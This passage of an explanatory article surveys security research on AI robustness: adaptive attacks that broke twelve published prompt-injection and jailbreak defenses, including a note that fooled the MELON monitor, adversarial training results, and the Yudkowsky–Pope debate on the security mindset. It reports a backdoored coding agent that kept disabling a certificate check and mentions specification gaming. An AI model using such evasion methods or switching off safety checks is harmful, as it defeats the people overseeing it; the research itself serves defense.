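Roesner and Kohno then tried to remove the unsafe behavior from one of the altered DGM agents by letting it continue to develop on other benchmarks. After the clean benchmark, 28 of its 30 programs were still unsafe, because leaving the check off did not lower the agent's score. After a general security benchmark, to which the researchers had added a certificate problem, 27 were unsafe. A benchmark designed to penalize turning off the check reduced the number to 8, but a developer could write such a benchmark only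 if they knew which flaw the attacker had planted.

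## What did security researchers change in the study of AI robustness?

Security researchers have changed how people test AI defenses more than they have improved the defenses. They brought three practices from their field: stating a threat model, testing a defense with attacks designed to beat it (adaptive attacks), and evaluating the whole system rather than only the model. The Washington lab did not introduce any of these to machine learning. It adopted threat modeling and adaptive attacks after others had, and it was one of several groups that argued for evaluating whole systems.

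### Naming the attacker

Researchers were attacking machine learning models long before the stop-sign stickers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, which Evtimov and Kohno wrote in 2020 with four researchers at Microsoft, lists 2004 work by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek attacked spam filters in 2005, and in 2010 Marco Barreno and colleagues studied how machine learning and security interact.

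Deep learning researchers then settled on the standard attacker that Gilmer's group criticized in 2018, one who can make only tiny changes to an image. This made results easy to compare, because anyone could report the share of images a model still labeled correctly, but it left out who the attacker was and what they wanted.

Sharif's group studied a more realistic attacker in 2016, using printed glasses, and the stop-sign team did the same with road signs a year later. In 2020, Evtimov, Kohno and their co-authors wrote that they were joining "a growing chorus" of researchers who doubted the standard assumptions about attackers, which fairly describes the lab's role.

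### Attacks designed for the defense

Kerckhoffs's principle, which the stop-sign team had used to justify its white-box tests, also applies to defenses. It requires testing them against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, because a defense that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one written by someone who knows how it works.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner did much to establish this kind of test. In 2017 they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The next year, they and Anish Athalye, who had worked on the 3D-printed turtle, circumvented defenses that relied on "obfuscated gradients". Such a defense disrupts the gradients that guide a white-box attack, for instance by adding randomness. The usual attack then fails, so the defense looks strong, but images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who works around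 the disrupted gradients can find them. Florian Tramèr, who had helped the stop-sign team attack object detectors, broke more published defenses with Carlini and others in 2020.

Many researchers stopped tailoring their attacks to the defense being tested when they turned to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complained in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most teams tested their defenses with a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defenses and tried to break each one. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer forbids.

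In one of the group's methods, an automated search, a language model generated variations on an attack, a program scored them and kept the most promising, and the cycle repeated. The group also used reinforcement learning, gradients and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Type of defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
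|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: every case tested. MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON: 95%. Data Sentinel: every case tested |

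On a standard set of fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%.

Knowing how the defense worked made attacks on MELON more successful. MELON runs an agent twice on the same material, first with the user's real request and then with only a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without details of how the defense worked. When Nasr and colleagues supplied those details, the search produced a better attack, which added a note telling any system summarizing the text to ignore the malicious instruction. The agent then followed that instruction only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

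As a group, people were still better attackers than the programs. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The result compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program.

These tests show whether a determined attacker can break a defense, but they don't measure how much work it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and their search against the detectors used each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a developer who had read only the original papers would have expected nearly all attacks to fail.

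### What happened in 2026

Later tests showed the same weakness to varying degrees. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

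*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models across nine defensive setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that worked was an ordinary program that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, a program can easily check for a secret because the developer knows in advance what it looks like, whereas harmful advice has no fixed wording.

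Other defenses leave the model as it is and use rules to control its actions, much like the systems that isolate an agent's apps or websites. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers had tested most of these defenses only on fixed attacks, the same mistake that had made the earlier defenses look strong. The group tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks every action against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the group used a small model and a single handwritten attack, which was probably not very good, since it did worse than the ordinary ones.

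Adaptive testing may soon need less human labor. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed new white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Against one safety model, the new attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for the older ones. The researchers want every new defense to be tested against at least this kind of automated attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) described adaptive testing of defenses for web agents as limited in scope.

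The lab followed other researchers in this area. *The Attacker Moves Second* lists no authors from the University of Washington, and the 2020 paper by Evtimov and Kohno cites Carlini, Athalye and Tramèr as evidence that fixed tests are misleading.

### Lessons from a product with millions of users

Washington had more of its own work to offer on the third habit, because its car experiments had already shown how a weakness in one part can expose the rest. Others made related arguments. In 2014, David Sculley and colleagues described how machine-learning models complicate the software around them, and in 2018 Nicolas Papernot applied ten classic security principles to machine learning.

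For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, then at Microsoft Research, and his co-authors got full access to machine learning systems with millions of users and looked for ways to attack them. They do not name the product or give success rates, so readers cannot tell how common each problem was. But few outsiders get such access, and testing a single model would have missed much of what the team found.

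The vulnerabilities were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, it could pass its result to the next model, which was not designed to handle it. Making each model more accurate does not fix this. Checkoway's team had found a similar problem in the Impala, where most of the flaws were between components from different companies.

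The group compared machine learning with several standard practices in software security:

- **Checking inputs:** A web form can reject characters that have no place in a name. It is much harder to define an invalid photograph. A car should ignore a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, but the large collections used to train detectors don't label printed signs separately from real ones. A model trained to reject bad inputs may itself be open to attack.
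- **Outside review:** Many security experts want designers to publish how a system works, so that others can find its flaws. But publishing a model's internal settings makes white-box attacks possible. The designers the group met preferred secrecy.
- **Updates:** A company can normally send out a repair as soon as it has one. But other programs may depend on the pattern of a model's outputs, and the group saw old models kept running beside new ones until enough new data had accumulated. Known weaknesses could therefore last a long time.
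- **Shared records:** Software companies use a public database of known vulnerabilities. The group proposed one for machine learning failures, with examples that developers could use to retrain their models.

Their general advice was to make attacks take more effort, since preventing them entirely is usually impossible. They took this from a principle that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975, which compares the effort an attack requires with the attacker's resources. The researchers noticed that their own attacks seldom worked the first time, even when they knew everything about the system. A service could therefore stop responding to someone who submits several suspicious inputs. They also noticed that a model's outputs for a physical adversarial object vary from one video frame to the next, so sudden changes could signal an attack.

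The number of attempts mattered for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Anthropic reported that attacks on the model in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attacks well. Limiting attempts would keep an attacker's success rate closer to 4.7%, unless the attacker could practice on their own copy of the system.

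Some of the 2020 advice has held up less well. The group suggested leaving the main model unchanged and adding defensive programs around it, which a company can replace quickly after a new attack. It also suggested using several models to check one another. Nasr and colleagues later got past every detector they tried, including combinations of detectors. Separate defensive programs are still easier to update, but adding more of them does not remove the weakness they share.

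### Why can't engineers patch a model?

Machine-learning models differ from ordinary software in how they can be repaired. A length check would stop the altered song that took over the Impala's CD player, along with any other song that is too long. Companies can be slow to make such repairs, as General Motors was, but a model has no equivalent line of code to correct, because its behavior comes from the combined effect of a huge number of internal settings.

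Narisetty and colleagues make the same comparison for prompt injection. For years, attackers could type database commands into a website's forms and the database would run them. Filters that looked for malicious text did not solve the problem. Programmers solved it by fixing each command's structure before inserting the user's text, so that the database could no longer run that text as a command. This works because database commands have a strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks.

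For images, the best-studied remedy is adversarial training. During training, a program attacks each picture and then teaches the model to label the attacked version correctly. If θ stands for the model's internal settings and J for its loss on the correct label, y, the goal is to find the θ that minimizes:

the average over all training images of [ the maximum of J(f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

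The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, and training solves the defender's problem, which contains it. This works better than training on a fixed collection of attacks because the attacks change as the model improves.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public ranking of the results. They measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may change each color value by up to ε. They run a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack and accept better attacks from others. To keep the standard test meaningful, they exclude defenses that use randomness or hide their gradients. The table compares the best models in the ranking with models that had no adversarial training. The limit ε is 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

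| Images | Training | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, best model | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, best model | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Training has clearly helped. In 2019 the best CIFAR-10 model in the ranking had a robust accuracy of 59.53%. But the current leader still fails on about a fifth of the pictures that it would otherwise label correctly, and CIFAR-10 is an easy collection. Progress on this test also seems to have slowed. The leading model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. (Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives a rival model 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues list that model at 73.10%.)

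The protection also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 186 hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The hardened models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the image collection and the kind of attack. The best ImageNet model in the table seems to avoid this loss only because it has a newer design than the ordinary model it is compared with.

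Adversarial training also doesn't protect against every kind of change. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary model correctly labeled 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three hardened models correctly labeled only 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training does help with such disturbances on average, but a model can evidently resist tiny pixel changes and still do badly in fog. The ranking doesn't test stickers, which change a small area a lot, so these percentages can't be used to predict how a car would read an altered sign.

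Researchers usually consider image defenses much easier to break than conventional security systems, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can break such defenses by themselves.

### The security mindset in AI alignment

The phrase "security mindset", which Schneier used in 2008 when he praised Kohno's course, reached a different group of AI researchers in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argues that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, used it in two fictional conversations between a security expert and an investor.

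MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) describes a hypothetical program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Of the roughly 10<sup>2,400</sup> possible inputs, 10<sup>100</sup> make the program misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to construct one. Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from the search rather than the malice behind it, because any process that selects strongly for some result can find states that the designer never considered.

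He then distinguishes "ordinary paranoia," which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from a deeper skill. A programmer who fears that someone will steal a password file might encrypt it and hide the key, but an attacker who can read the file may be able to find the key too. The deeper skill is to remove the assumption that nobody will read the file. The computer can store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. It can still check what a user types, and a thief who reads the file does not get the passwords.

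For AI, this means that a system's safety should not depend on its designers guessing correctly. Designers who expect an AI to improve slowly might plan to watch it and press a button if something goes wrong. Yudkowsky would have the system stop by itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval, so that the speed of improvement doesn't matter. He also wants designers to avoid building an AI that would harm people if it could, even if it is too weak to do so.

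The second conversation, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about a company that wants to build trading drones first and make them secure later. The expert replies that security can't be added at the end, because every part an attacker's input can reach has to be robust. She also doubts an outside adviser can help much. If the odds against success are a million to one, good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, which is still hopeless.

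The results on image classifiers support Yudkowsky's argument about searches. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model is right about 95% of the time, yet a search through tiny changes can make it misclassify every picture. His remedy is harder to apply to a model. A programmer can replace passwords with hashes because the programmer knows exactly which inputs the computer should accept, but nobody can define a stop sign that precisely, let alone good conduct. The remedy is easier to apply to the software around a model, where a rule can require a person's approval before an agent acts.

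The claim that security can't come later is more doubtful. One reader of the dialogues offered PayPal as a counterexample, since the company succeeded largely by fighting fraud, a problem it had not expected at the start. But PayPal could survive some losses while it learned, and Yudkowsky worries about a technology whose first serious failure might be the last. The odds in the dialogue are illustrations, not estimates from real projects. The same reader doubted that ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill differ in kind. The dialogue includes examples of the distinction but no evidence that it divides people into two groups.

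### Is machine learning like computer security?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, rejected the comparison in 2023. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he argues that most fields are unlike computer security, so intuitions from security are a poor guide to which AI research will succeed. For example, he thinks a security mindset would be a terrible way to teach children good values.

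Pope's main reason is that training has no opponent looking for holes in the designer's plan. Mathematical laws determine what a model learns. He accepts that an AI with bad goals would be an opponent, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate, but he sees the task of alignment as preventing such an AI from ever existing. He expects existing methods to keep working as AI improves, with ordinary engineering problems along the way. When a model learns something unwanted, he looks for the training step that rewarded it. He advises not rewarding bad actions, though he admits this can be difficult.

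Pope is right that the laws of training are not adversaries, but this does not fully answer Yudkowsky, who had said that a search is dangerous even without an adversary. Training is a search for settings that score well, and it can find some that score well for the wrong reasons. For example, an attacker designed the benchmark for the coding agents, but the agents learned to switch off the certificate check through their own process of improvement. Pope recognizes this problem, which researchers call specification gaming. He thinks large models have made it much easier to solve because they start out better at inferring what people are likely to mean.

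The comparison with children has problems too. One reply to Pope's essay argues that a security mindset does help in raising intelligent, independent children. Also, no stranger can copy a child and try thousands of sentences on the copy until one works. People who attack language models can do something close to that, and they often succeed, as the 12 broken defenses show. So a model does face the kind of opponent that security researchers study once it is released.

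Those attacks do not refute Pope, however. A model that obeys a malicious email has failed to distinguish instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't, which is different from having goals that conflict with its maker's. The two men disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce such goals. Experiments on trained models, unlike analogies with passwords or children, can provide evidence about that.

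### Where the stop-sign researchers went

The team behind the stickers has since moved to different institutions. Evtimov went to Meta, and Fernandes joined the University of California, San Diego, the lab's partner in the car experiments. Tramèr, who worked with them on object detectors, moved to ETH Zürich. He was one of the main contributors to *The Attacker Moves Second*, and he and two colleagues proposed the competition in which people broke every defense they were given.
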